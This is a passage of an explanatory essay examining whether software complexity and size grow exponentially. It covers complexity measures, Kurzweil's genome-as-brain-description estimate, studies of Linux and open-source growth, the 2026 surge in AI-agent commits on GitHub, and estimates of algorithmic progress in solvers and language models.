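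*Halstead/McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, takes the opposite view to Landman's team. It fits the measures to 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects and argues that most researchers wrongly assume a straight-line relationship between them and lines of code. A 2023 post on the same blog argued that neither Halstead's measure nor McCabe's predicts anything of interest better than a line count.

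The two positions are partly compatible. Two methods of the same length can have very different numbers of decisions, but that difference doesn't necessarily help predict errors or costs.

Claims about growth usually concern whole programs. When decisions and lines are added up over a whole program, the two totals track each other closely, so they should have similar doubling times unless programming style changes. The tool used in the encryption study, however, averages cyclomatic complexity over files. If a program doubles in size by adding more files of the same kind, its total complexity doubles but its average stays the same.

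### Description length

Ideally, padding a program should not increase its measured complexity. Kurzweil starts from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's definition of the complexity of a string of bits as the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print the string and stop. This is the string's description length, written K(x) for a string x. A million-bit file that repeats one 1,000-bit pattern 1,000 times has a description length of only a little over 1,000 bits.

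Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, however long x is. Attaching a translator to a program converts it from one language to another, and this adds only the length of the translator.

The trouble is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one existed and was 100,000 bits long. A programmer could add a few instructions to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one with a description length above a million bits. The combined program would be barely longer than 100,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. (If it were longer, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction.)

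People can use file compression instead, but it gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. A compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is one description of the original, so the shortest description can't be longer than that, but it can be much shorter. Kurzweil's example is a file containing the first million bits of pi. Most compression programs can't shrink it because the bits look random, but a short program can generate them.

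Random text has the greatest description length because there are too few short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself, so a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits. A working program of the same size will have a shorter description because it contains repetition and other patterns.

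Kurzweil recognized that an object can hold a lot of information without being complex. He estimated that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock could hold 10²⁷ bits, far more than the human genome, but the rock isn't more complex than a person. He proposed replacing each random stretch of data with an instruction to "put random bits" there, and doing the same for arbitrary data such as the names and numbers in a phone book.

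This matches intuition better, but somebody has to decide which information is arbitrary. For example, the digits in a phone book may be arbitrary to a programmer, but they matter to anyone making a call.

### The genome as a description of the brain

Kurzweil's argument that the brain is simple enough to reverse engineer depends on this kind of measure. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million, then removes 90%, citing research on DNA compression, which leaves 80 million bytes. He also assumes that a simpler algorithm could replace much of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins, and settles on a range of 30 to 100 million bytes.

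He checks this by starting from the genes. If 26,000 genes have 3,000 useful bases each, they hold about 20 million bytes. Many three-letter "words" of DNA are synonyms, so he reduces the figure to about 12 million to account for these and for repetition. He then assumes that the DNA controlling the genes contains the same amount again, for a total of 24 million.

The 90% saving looks much too high. Many of the genome's repeated stretches are old copies that have since mutated, and specialised compression programs typically still need about 1.6 bits per base pair to store a human genome exactly. That would leave around 600 million bytes. On the lower figures, Kurzweil himself says nobody could yet reliably estimate how much a simpler algorithm would save.

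But even 600 million bytes is tiny compared with the 10¹⁸ bits he estimates for the connections and chemical levels of a mature brain. His claim that the genome contains less information than the program for Microsoft Word is weaker, because he compresses only the genome.

By 2010 Kurzweil had converted the estimate into lines of code. He took 50 million bytes for the compressed genome, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines. The biologist P. Z. Myers wrote a scathing criticism, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, arguing that the genome is only the data, and that the program is the development of the organism, in which cells respond to each other and to their surroundings.

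Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of just 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. Biologists couldn't work out what it does from its sequence, so they had to run experiments on how it interacts with other proteins. By Myers's account, Kurzweil's calculation counts the genetic instructions but leaves out the cell's role in carrying them out.

Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil's statement that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears" and responds with an argument much like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

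Kurzweil had already considered the cell in 2005, when he wrote that its machinery, including the proteins that control genes and the ribosomes that build new proteins, would not change the order of magnitude. *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes a reply in which Kurzweil said he was not proposing to build a brain from its genome, only answering people who thought building one would take trillions of lines of code. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (Skepticblog, 2010) points out that Kurzweil and Myers agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone.

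Skepticblog considered it more interesting to ask how much can be learned about the brain's complexity from the genome. Myers argued that a small "seed" of information doesn't limit how complex the process it starts can become. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information goes into the software people run on it.

In terms of description length, the dispute is about the middle terms of this inequality:

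K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell, given the genome) + K(outside influences) + constant

The chip analogy works for outside influences, because software comes from outside the chip. Kurzweil accepts this for learning, which is partly why his figure for a mature brain is so much larger than his figure for the genome. His argument about the cell is stronger. The genome already contains the recipes for the cell's proteins, so a description doesn't have to list them again. Protein folding follows from the laws of chemistry, and simulating it may take a huge amount of computation without adding much to the description. But he asserts that the cell's contribution is small without measuring it.

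Myers is right that a short description can be extremely hard to find or use, and this matters more for a forecast. The genome produces a brain only with the help of a cell, and simulating the cell would require knowledge that biologists didn't have. Dividing 25 million bytes by 25 bytes per line doesn't show how many lines programmers would have to write, or how long they would take. Myers also complained that Kurzweil had no baseline for how much scientists already knew about the brain and no way to measure how fast they were learning. The genome estimate provides neither, because it is a single number with no trend.

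### Which measures could show exponential growth?

A claim of exponential growth requires a measure on a ratio scale. Several of these measures are on a ratio scale, but only when used to measure something narrower than complexity.

| Measure | Ratio scale? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Yes, for the amount of text | Layout, languages and counting rules vary |
| Number of decisions | Yes | Treats easy and hard decisions alike |
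| Cyclomatic complexity | Yes, for independent paths | Splitting a routine raises the total |
| Halstead volume | Yes, in bits | Depends on what counts as a symbol |
| Halstead effort | Only if his theory of mental work holds | Weak psychological basis |
| Function points | Only if one accepts the weights | Grading takes judgement |
| Description length | Approximately, for long descriptions | No general way to compute it |
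| Compressed file size | Yes, with a fixed compression program | Gives only an upper bound |

Growth rates can differ even between two valid ratio scales. When a routine goes from one decision to three, its number of decisions triples but its cyclomatic complexity only doubles, from 2 to 4. The choice of language can shift description lengths, much as moving the zero of the scale would, but the shift matters less as descriptions get longer.

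Some popular scores don't qualify at all. The Maintainability Index, which The Shape of Code discusses, combines three of the measures:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(Halstead volume) − 0.23 (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

The 171 is an arbitrary starting point, so a program that scores 80 is not twice as maintainable as one that scores 40. An exponential curve fitted to these scores would have no meaningful doubling time. Lines of code do have a meaningful doubling time if the counting rules stay the same, but it measures growth in the amount of text that programmers have to maintain. For example, one of the two leap-year functions has twice as many lines as the other, but both give the same answer for every year.

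## Has software grown exponentially?

Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that he lacked the data to track doubling times for software complexity. Researchers have much more data on software size, but whether the growth looks exponential depends on what they count. Most individual programs keep growing, though rarely at a constant percentage. In the largest archive of public code, new files grew exponentially for about twenty years, while activity in a smaller collection of open-source projects peaked in 2013 and then fell. In 2026, AI coding agents increased activity faster than either trend.

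### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied large commercial systems, such as IBM's OS/360, and formulated eight laws of software evolution between 1974 and 1996. They apply to programs that have to keep adapting because people use them in a changing world. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, list them:

| Law | Date | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
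| Continuing change | 1974 | A program that doesn't adapt becomes less and less satisfactory |
| Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex unless someone works to simplify it |
| Self-regulation | 1974 | Feedback regulates how a program evolves |
| Constant work rate | 1980 | An organisation's rate of work on a program stays about the same |
| Conservation of familiarity | 1980 | Growth is limited by how much change developers and users can absorb |
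| Continuing growth | 1980 | A program needs more and more functions to keep its users satisfied |
| Declining quality | 1996 | Quality seems to fall unless developers adapt the program to new conditions |
| Feedback system | 1974/1996 | Development involves feedback among many people at many levels |

None of these laws gives a growth rate. But if an organisation does a constant amount of work on an increasingly complex program, growth should slow down. Władysław Turski turned this idea into a formula, which Feitelson (2011), in *Perpetual Development*, explains. A program with s modules has about s² possible interactions between them. If developers have to consider all of these, then a fixed effort E per release gives

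growth per release = E / s²

The size then rises as the cube root of the number of releases, so doubling it takes eight times as many releases. A program that reached 1,000 modules at release 10 would reach 2,000 only at release 80. This curve fitted some of Lehman's data better than a straight line did, but a straight line fitted other data quite well.

### The growth of Linux

Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, looked for this slowdown in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They measured 96 versions released between March 1994 and January 2000. They had expected growth to slow because open-source projects usually do less planning than companies. Instead, Linux sped up. A quadratic formula fitted the development versions very closely, with an r² of 0.997:

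Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

Here Y is the number of lines, without comments and blank lines, and X is the number of days since version 1.0.

Researchers call this "superlinear" growth because the kernel gained more lines each year than the year before, but it is slower than exponential growth. According to the formula, the kernel's size first doubled in 288 days, and the next three doublings took 395, 550 and 773 days. The growth rate fell from about 100% a year to about 27%.

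Feitelson later tested several growth models on Linux data from 1994 to 2011, using 205 monthly measurements:

| Model | Average error, in lines of code |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 396,000 |
| Exponential | 367,000 |
| Cubic | 315,000 |
| Quadratic | 205,000 |
| Quadratic until 2002, then exponential | 133,000 |
| Three straight lines, each steeper than the last | 84,000 |

A single exponential did only slightly better than a straight line. The ranking needs some care, though, because three separate lines have more adjustable numbers than one curve and so can fit the data more easily. The cubic result is also odd, since a full cubic includes every quadratic as a special case and should have done about as well as the quadratic. Feitelson may have fitted a restricted version.

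The three lines have slopes of 660, 1,385 and 3,541 lines of code a day. Feitelson concluded that Linux was growing faster than ever, which was true of the number of lines added each day but not of the percentage growth rate. The kernel grew by an average of 28.8% a year over the whole period, but by 2011 it had 9.7 million lines and was gaining about 1.3 million a year, or 13%.

Complexity didn't slow Linux down as Turski's formula predicts, partly because Linux's workforce grew. Feitelson suggests that a successful open-source project attracts more developers, who then make it more successful. He found a correlation of 0.69 between the number of active developers and the net gain in lines. Lehman's fourth law assumes a constant rate of work, so it doesn't describe Linux well.

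The kernel's structure probably helped too. Israeli and Feitelson found that about 60% of its lines were in two directories, one for hardware devices and one for different types of processor. Someone adding support for a new printer doesn't need to consider every interaction with the code for every sound card.

### A typical growth rate

Linux is an unusually successful project. For a more general figure, Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, assembled 404 million lines of code, mostly from open-source projects. The 2,118 open-source projects they analysed had a median growth factor of 1.21 a year, and they put the doubling time at 42 months. (Growth of exactly 21% a year would give about 44 months.)

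They calculated each project's growth from its first and last sizes alone:

growth factor = (S / S₀)^(1/r)

S₀ is the size at the start, S is the size at the end and r is the number of years between them. The formula gives the constant growth rate that would take the size from S₀ to S. It assumes exponential growth and can't test for it, because it uses only the first and last sizes.

If a program grows linearly from 100,000 to 200,000 lines over ten years, the formula gives a growth factor of 1.07, the same as for a program that grew by 7% every year.

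Hatton and colleagues knew this. They plotted every project and found no general formula, only "a bewildering array of bursts, retreats, oscillations". They chose the end-point rate because it was simple and managers already knew it from finance. They also noted that exponential growth would generally require an exponentially growing supply of programmers.

Their 95% confidence interval, from 1.20 to 1.22, is for the median. Individual projects varied far more. The middle half grew by 8% to 47% a year, which corresponds to doubling times from nearly nine years to less than two. By Hatton and colleagues' own figures, a quarter of the projects grew by more than 47% a year, although they write that very few grew at rates much outside the narrow interval.

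The sample also favours growth, because the researchers looked for projects that were in continual use and generally getting bigger. Half of the projects had at most 4.5 years of history. At the median growth rate, that allows little more than one doubling, so exponential growth would have been hard to distinguish from other growth curves even with a careful comparison.

Hatton and colleagues also list some much longer records. Software in military aircraft grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4A in 1960 to 5.7 million in the F-35 in 2013, an average of 18% a year. Software for crewed space missions grew by 28% a year between 1968 and 1989. These figures compare different products, so they show how much software engineers put into each new vehicle, not how one program evolved. (The F-35 is the Joint Strike Fighter, which Kurzweil credited with tens of millions of lines. The two figures presumably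 cover different parts of its software.)

All of these rates are well below Moore's law. A 1,000-line program from 1965 that doubled every two years would have reached about 20 billion lines by the time Hatton and colleagues did the calculation, far more than any real program has.

### Do projects follow a quadratic curve?

*A large-scale analysis of production effort changes in software projects* (Szabados, 2024) used the whole history of each project instead of its end points. It covered 875 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Most had more than 3,000 commits, or saved sets of changes. Szabados measured "effort" as the running total of lines inserted and deleted, so removing bad code counted as much as writing new code.

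A quadratic curve fitted this total with an r² above 0.95 in 73% of projects, and a straight line did so in 41%. These two groups overlap because a straight line is a special case of a quadratic. Szabados concluded that the results challenge the perception of rapid, exponential improvement in the efficiency of software development.

The fits don't rule out exponential growth, because Szabados didn't fit an exponential for comparison and a quadratic can reach an r² of 0.95 even on exponential data. If a quantity doubles exactly five times, with no noise, the best quadratic fits evenly spaced measurements of it with an r² of 0.988. At Hatton and colleagues' median rate, five doublings would take about 18 years. The r² falls below 0.95 only with more doublings, and is about 0.91 after ten.

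The straight-line fits are more informative for old projects. Lehman's fourth law predicts a constant rate of insertions and deletions over decades. Szabados also examined some projects that began before 2000 and found no outside event that had a lasting effect on all of them, even though computers became much faster and programmers gained the internet, better tools and new management methods. But the growth of one project is weak evidence about the growth of all software, since programmers can start new projects.

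### Public code as a whole

In 2008, Deshpande and Riehle reported that open source as a whole was growing exponentially in lines of code and number of projects. They studied 5,122 popular projects from 1995 to 2006. Two larger studies have since reached opposite conclusions about what happened next.

Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, used Software Heritage, an archive that tries to collect all public source code. They dated each file by the earliest commit that contained it and counted identical copies only once. From about 1999, the production of new files and commits grew at a steady exponential rate, with new files doubling every 22 months and new commits every 30 months.

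For *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, Dorner, Capraro and colleagues returned in June 2021 to Deshpande and Riehle's source, a website now called Open Hub. They confirmed the early exponential growth but found that it ended around 2009. Lines added per month peaked at 184 million in April 2013 and had fallen to their 2005 level by the end of 2020. Commits and contributors peaked at about the same time.

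| | Software Heritage | Open Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 46.4 million code sources, up to February 2018 | 172,833 projects, 1991–2020 |
| What researchers counted | New files and commits | Lines added, commits, contributors and new projects |
| Duplicates | Identical files and commits count once | Removed 621 projects flagged as duplicates |
| Very active projects | Included | Left out in their busiest months |
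| Result | Steady exponential growth | Exponential growth, a peak in 2013, then decline |

The difference between a rate and a stock doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies measured new material and both counted commits.

The choice of projects matters more. Open Hub focuses on collaborative open-source projects, while Software Heritage also collects personal websites, example code and documents that people write on GitHub. If programmers moved from big shared projects to millions of small ones, Software Heritage would record growth and Open Hub could record a decline.

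Dorner and colleagues also found a sharp drop in new projects on Open Hub in 2011 that they couldn't explain, and they suspected that the site was missing newer, smaller ones. That alone could produce a peak. If a list included only projects that started before 2011, its total activity would fall as those projects wound down, even if new projects were multiplying elsewhere.

To remove errors, Dorner and colleagues also dropped any monthly figure above a fixed limit, such as 708 commits in one project. A project with 700 commits counted in full, but if it grew to 710, it counted as zero. The rule excluded large projects such as Linux and Kubernetes and removed 38% of the added lines in the data. If work became more concentrated in large projects, the rule would make some of that growth look like a decline.

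Dorner and colleagues suggest that duplication may explain the rapid growth in Software Heritage. This is only partly convincing, because Rousseau and colleagues had already removed exact copies. Near-copies remain a problem, since a copied file with one changed character counts as a new file.

The archive's coverage could also exaggerate growth. A file from 1995 is in Software Heritage only if somebody kept it and later made it public, while a file from 2017 may have been on GitHub from the day its author wrote it. Missing old files make past output look smaller than it was. Public code also grows when companies publish code that was previously private, even if they aren't writing more than before.

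GitHub's 2025 annual report, summarised in @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* (2025), counted about a billion commits in a year, 25% more than the year before. The count apparently covers only public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code and its history). Some of this activity may have moved to GitHub from other sites, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a general decline in public programming since 2013.

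The 22-month doubling time may not have lasted either. The Software Heritage archive held 3.98 billion different files in February 2018. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) gives both 12 billion and 14 billion for February 2023. Doubling every 22 months would have produced about 26 billion. The actual increase implies a doubling time of 33 to 38 months, although the archive's size also depends on how quickly it finds and copies new code.

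Public code therefore probably kept growing after 2013, and the Open Hub peak more likely reflects which projects the site tracked and how the researchers filtered them. The evidence that this growth had one constant doubling time is weaker than the evidence that it continued.

### More code, simpler functions

Israeli and Feitelson measured cyclomatic complexity, which is based on the number of decisions in the code, in 810 versions of Linux from 1994 to 2008. Total complexity rose as the kernel grew, but the average per function fell. The median function scored 4 in 1994 and 2 from 2003 onwards. The share of functions above McCabe's suggested limit of 10 fell from 15% to about 8%.

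The average fell mainly because developers added many small functions, but the number of very complex functions kept rising. Version 1.0 had 15 functions with a score of 50 or more, and version 2.6 had about 400. These functions were a shrinking share of the kernel, but developers had many more of them to maintain.

Some reductions came from redesigning the code. The most complex function in the data set reached a score of almost 600, largely because it had a long list of cases for handling different requests. In the development version, programmers replaced the list with a lookup table, and the score dropped to 6. This is an example of the weakness Shepperd had described in the measure.

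These results don't settle whether Lehman's second law is right, because if complexity falls rather than rises, a defender can say that someone worked to reduce it. Israeli and Feitelson found no evidence that complexity was slowing the growth of Linux. In *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel*, Jbara, Matan and Feitelson add that developers kept extending some of the most complex functions, so a high complexity score didn't make those functions impossible to maintain.

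Total complexity is the relevant figure for the growth rate. Complexity per line was roughly stable from 2002, so total complexity and lines of code grew at about the same rate after that. Average complexity per function fell.

Israeli and Feitelson also tried to measure what Linux could do. They counted system calls, the requests that other programs can make to the kernel. Growth in system calls seemed to slow after 2003, while the number of configuration options grew faster and faster. Both are reasonable measures of functionality, so even for one well-documented program, how capability grows depends on the measure used.

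### Code written with AI

Almost all of this data predates the widespread use of AI agents that can change several files, run tests and submit the result with little human help. GitHub's 2026 report counted 34.3 billion commits across all repositories in the year to September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) gives the report's totals for earlier years as 10.0 billion in 2024 and 12.9 billion in 2025. Annual growth rose from 29% to 166%. At constant rates, that would cut the doubling time from 33 months to less than nine.

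Agents account for a large part of the increase. They opened about 4 million pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026). By September 2026 the monthly figure was 110 million, @IT reports. That is a doubling time of less than three months. The agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. That share can't exceed 100%, but the number of pull requests can keep growing.

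Some headline figures are misleading. In April 2026, DonanımHaber reported that GitHub was on course for 14 billion commits that year, a 14-fold increase. It appears to have compared the 1 billion commits to public repositories in 2025 with the projected total for all repositories in 2026. All repositories received 12.9 billion commits in 2025, so 14 billion would have been an increase of about 9%, though commits did surge later in 2026.

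The monthly figures are also hard to combine. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* quotes GitHub as saying that monthly commits grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 7.38 billion for September.

Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) puts the three figures together and calls the growth exponential. But the first doubling took almost four months, and at the final month's pace, doubling would take about three weeks. Either growth was much faster than exponential or GitHub changed what it was counting.

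The monthly figures also seem inconsistent with the annual total. If every month from October to April had 1.4 billion commits and the number then rose steadily to 2.9 billion in August, the year would total about 26.5 billion, well short of 34.3 billion. Fitting any growth curve to these three months would be unwise.

### Volume, complexity and value

The number of commits can grow faster than the amount of code. Dorner and colleagues found that one contributor had 453,380 commits in one month because someone had split a large change to a database and log files into tiny pieces. An agent that saves its work after every step will also create more commits than a programmer who saves once a day, even if they write the same program.

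These figures also don't measure the structure of the code. Agents' pull requests are somewhat more likely to change several files (87%, compared with 79% for pull requests without a detected agent), but changing a name throughout a project also affects many files. Total complexity could start growing more slowly than the number of lines if agents repeat themselves more than people do, or write more small functions, but checking this would require measuring the code itself.

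There is better evidence that projects find the changes useful enough to accept. In September 2026, projects accepted 90% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the rate for agents was 83%, slightly below the rate for the others. Most of the new activity is therefore unlikely to be rejected junk. Still, an abandoned demo and a feature that millions of people use each count as one accepted change. About 55% of all commits since June went into new repositories, many of which may never have users.

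Security updates are closer to a measure of value, because they fix known weaknesses. According to @IT, the pace of updates that reduce known vulnerabilities roughly doubled in 2026, while commits rose more, by a factor of 2.7. The doubling is still a large improvement in something users need.

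## How fast do algorithms improve on fixed hardware?

Researchers often measure what software can do, rather than how much of it there is, by fixing the task and the computer and counting the operations a program needs. This count is on a ratio scale, so a method that needs half as many operations is twice as efficient. Algorithmic progress is the fall in this count over time. Some software has improved much faster than hardware, but algorithms for nearly half of the standard textbook problems have barely improved. The efficiency of language models seems to increase several-fold each year, though the estimates are very uncertain.

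### Two famous examples

Kurzweil took his main example from the algorithms expert Jon Bentley. The task is to solve an elliptic partial differential equation, the type that describes how heat settles in a solid block, on a grid with 64 points on each side. Between 1945 and 1985, better methods cut the number of operations by a factor of 300,000. Kurzweil gives this as an improvement of 38% a year (it is nearer 37%), with a doubling time of 2.2 years. Unlike his speech-recognition figures, this comparison excludes hardware.

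The mathematician Martin Grötschel reported a larger gain in linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the costs and limits are all weighted sums. He credited algorithms with a 43,000-fold speed-up between 1988 and 2003, and hardware with a 1,000-fold one.

Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solver CPLEX, describes the test behind the larger number in his slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The task was to solve one production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX, started in November 2002 on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, took 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which made it about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

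So the 43,000 comes from a real comparison of software on fixed hardware, but for a single problem. Nobody ran the old program on an old computer. The figure of about 82 years is an estimate of how long it would have taken at a thousandth of the speed. Bixby also notes that the algorithm was George Dantzig's simplex method from 1947, which programmers had found much better ways to implement.

The speed roughly doubled every year in both halves of the period, which looks like exponential growth, but progress then slowed sharply. By 2015, Bixby was reporting little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) found an average algorithmic speed-up of about nine times over the two decades, or 12% a year, some of which came before 2004. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period. According to the study,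 these averages hide very high variance and understate progress, because the old programs couldn't solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

Progress lasted longer in mixed-integer programming, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Bixby reports a 29,530-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, a much broader test than one planning model. Part of this came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers worked through a "theoretical backlog" of published ideas, some decades old. Such a backlog can produce rapid progress for a while, but it can run out.

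### Are these examples typical?

In 2010, scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson point out that the supporting data came only from linear programming.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thought Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She looked at logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, and concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

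Measured progress on the logic problems depends heavily on which examples are chosen. In Boolean satisfiability, a solver must decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Solvers in competitions improved by only 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, while surveys that picked their problems afterwards found much faster progress. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective reports. She suspects that even her own estimates are optimistic, because researchers tend to improve whatever is easy to measure.

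Her other domains are measured in different units. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades, and hardware probably accounts for about half of the gain. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set the records also grew about 10,000-fold. Both trends are steady and linear, and neither gives a percentage growth rate for software.

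Sherry and Thompson applied one rule to a much larger sample: 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family gives exact solutions to one type of problem. They counted an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem, n. Going from n² to n log n would count, but halving the operations at every size would not.

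Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the original method took exponentially more operations as the problem grew and a later one did not. For the rest, the comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size, n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
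|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Some families show no improvement because their algorithms were already as good as mathematics allows. The survey leaves out approximate methods, which people often use when an exact answer takes too long. Work like Bixby's does not count as an improvement under the rule, since a faster version of the simplex method may have the same worst case as the original.

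### Why an average yearly rate can mislead

One of the survey's families shows the problem clearly. Given a list of daily gains and losses, the task is to find the unbroken run of days with the largest total. The obvious method adds up every possible run from scratch, which takes about n³ operations. Sherry and Thompson give the history, from which one can calculate the approximate number of operations:

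| Date | Operations | 1,000 days | 1 million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |
| By 1979 | n² | 1 million | 10¹² |
| By 1979 | n log n | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 1982 | n | 1,000 | 1 million |

The 1982 method goes through the list once. For each day, it either extends the best run ending the day before or starts a new run. No later method can be much faster, because any method has to read all n numbers.

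The improvement for 1,000 days averages 37% a year from 1977 to 2021, the same as for Bentley's equation. For a million days, it averages 87%. But all of the improvement happened in the first five years, so a semi-logarithmic plot would show a few steps and then a flat line.

Jumps like these are common. Kurzweil mentions the fast Fourier transform of 1965, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with 1,024 points, it cut the number of operations by a factor of about 200 in one step, a gain equal to more than seven doublings of hardware speed.

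Grace, however, found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. The two findings are compatible because she mostly followed working programs, which benefit from many small changes, whereas worst-case complexity changes one discovery at a time.

Speed-ups also don't always let people solve much larger problems. If each extra item doubles the work, a program that runs 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

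### Measuring progress in language models

There is no formula for the number of operations needed to write a good essay. Researchers therefore fix a level of performance and ask how much computation developers need to train a model that reaches it. OpenAI defines algorithmic efficiency in AI this way, by analogy with classic problems such as sorting. The usual model is

effective compute = A · C

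where C is the number of operations used in training and A is the efficiency of the software relative to some starting year. If a 2022 model needed 10²³ operations to reach a certain score and a 2024 model needs 10²², A has grown tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

In practice, A is the improvement that remains after accounting for computation, so it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain.

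*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well models predict the next word in two standard collections of text. The computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, although growth in computing power contributed even more to performance. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halves every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

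Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the 2024 study behind the eight-month figure assumed that software improves exponentially with time. The figure is therefore not evidence that progress is exponential. The study also assumed that software was equally good at every laboratory on a given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this second assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the study's interval widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

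### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind these gains. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total gain to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies.

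Larger training runs explained much of the gap. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better rule, whose benefits both depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

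A little algebra shows how one invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one grows as a power p of the training computation C, and C grows exponentially at rate c:

advantage = a · C^p and C = C₀ · e^(ct)

so advantage = a · C₀^p · e^(pct)

The advantage grows exponentially at rate pc, even if nobody has invented anything since the start. Computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so with p = 0.35 the advantage would grow by about 64% a year.

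Gundlach and colleagues calculate almost the same rate, 63% a year, when they compare modern transformers with LSTMs. These transformers use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. Compared with ordinary transformers, they have a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. The rate therefore depends on which old method the researcher picks as the baseline.

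The rate of algorithmic improvement also depends on how much computation the developer uses for training. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the estimated gain over the whole period could be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence for scale-dependence by treating it as conclusive. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the headline figure extrapolates across about five powers of ten. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap. If the result holds, growth in A could slow when computing budgets stop growing. In the extreme case *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers, a better algorithm helps only developers with enough computation to take advantage of it.

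### Better data and better small models

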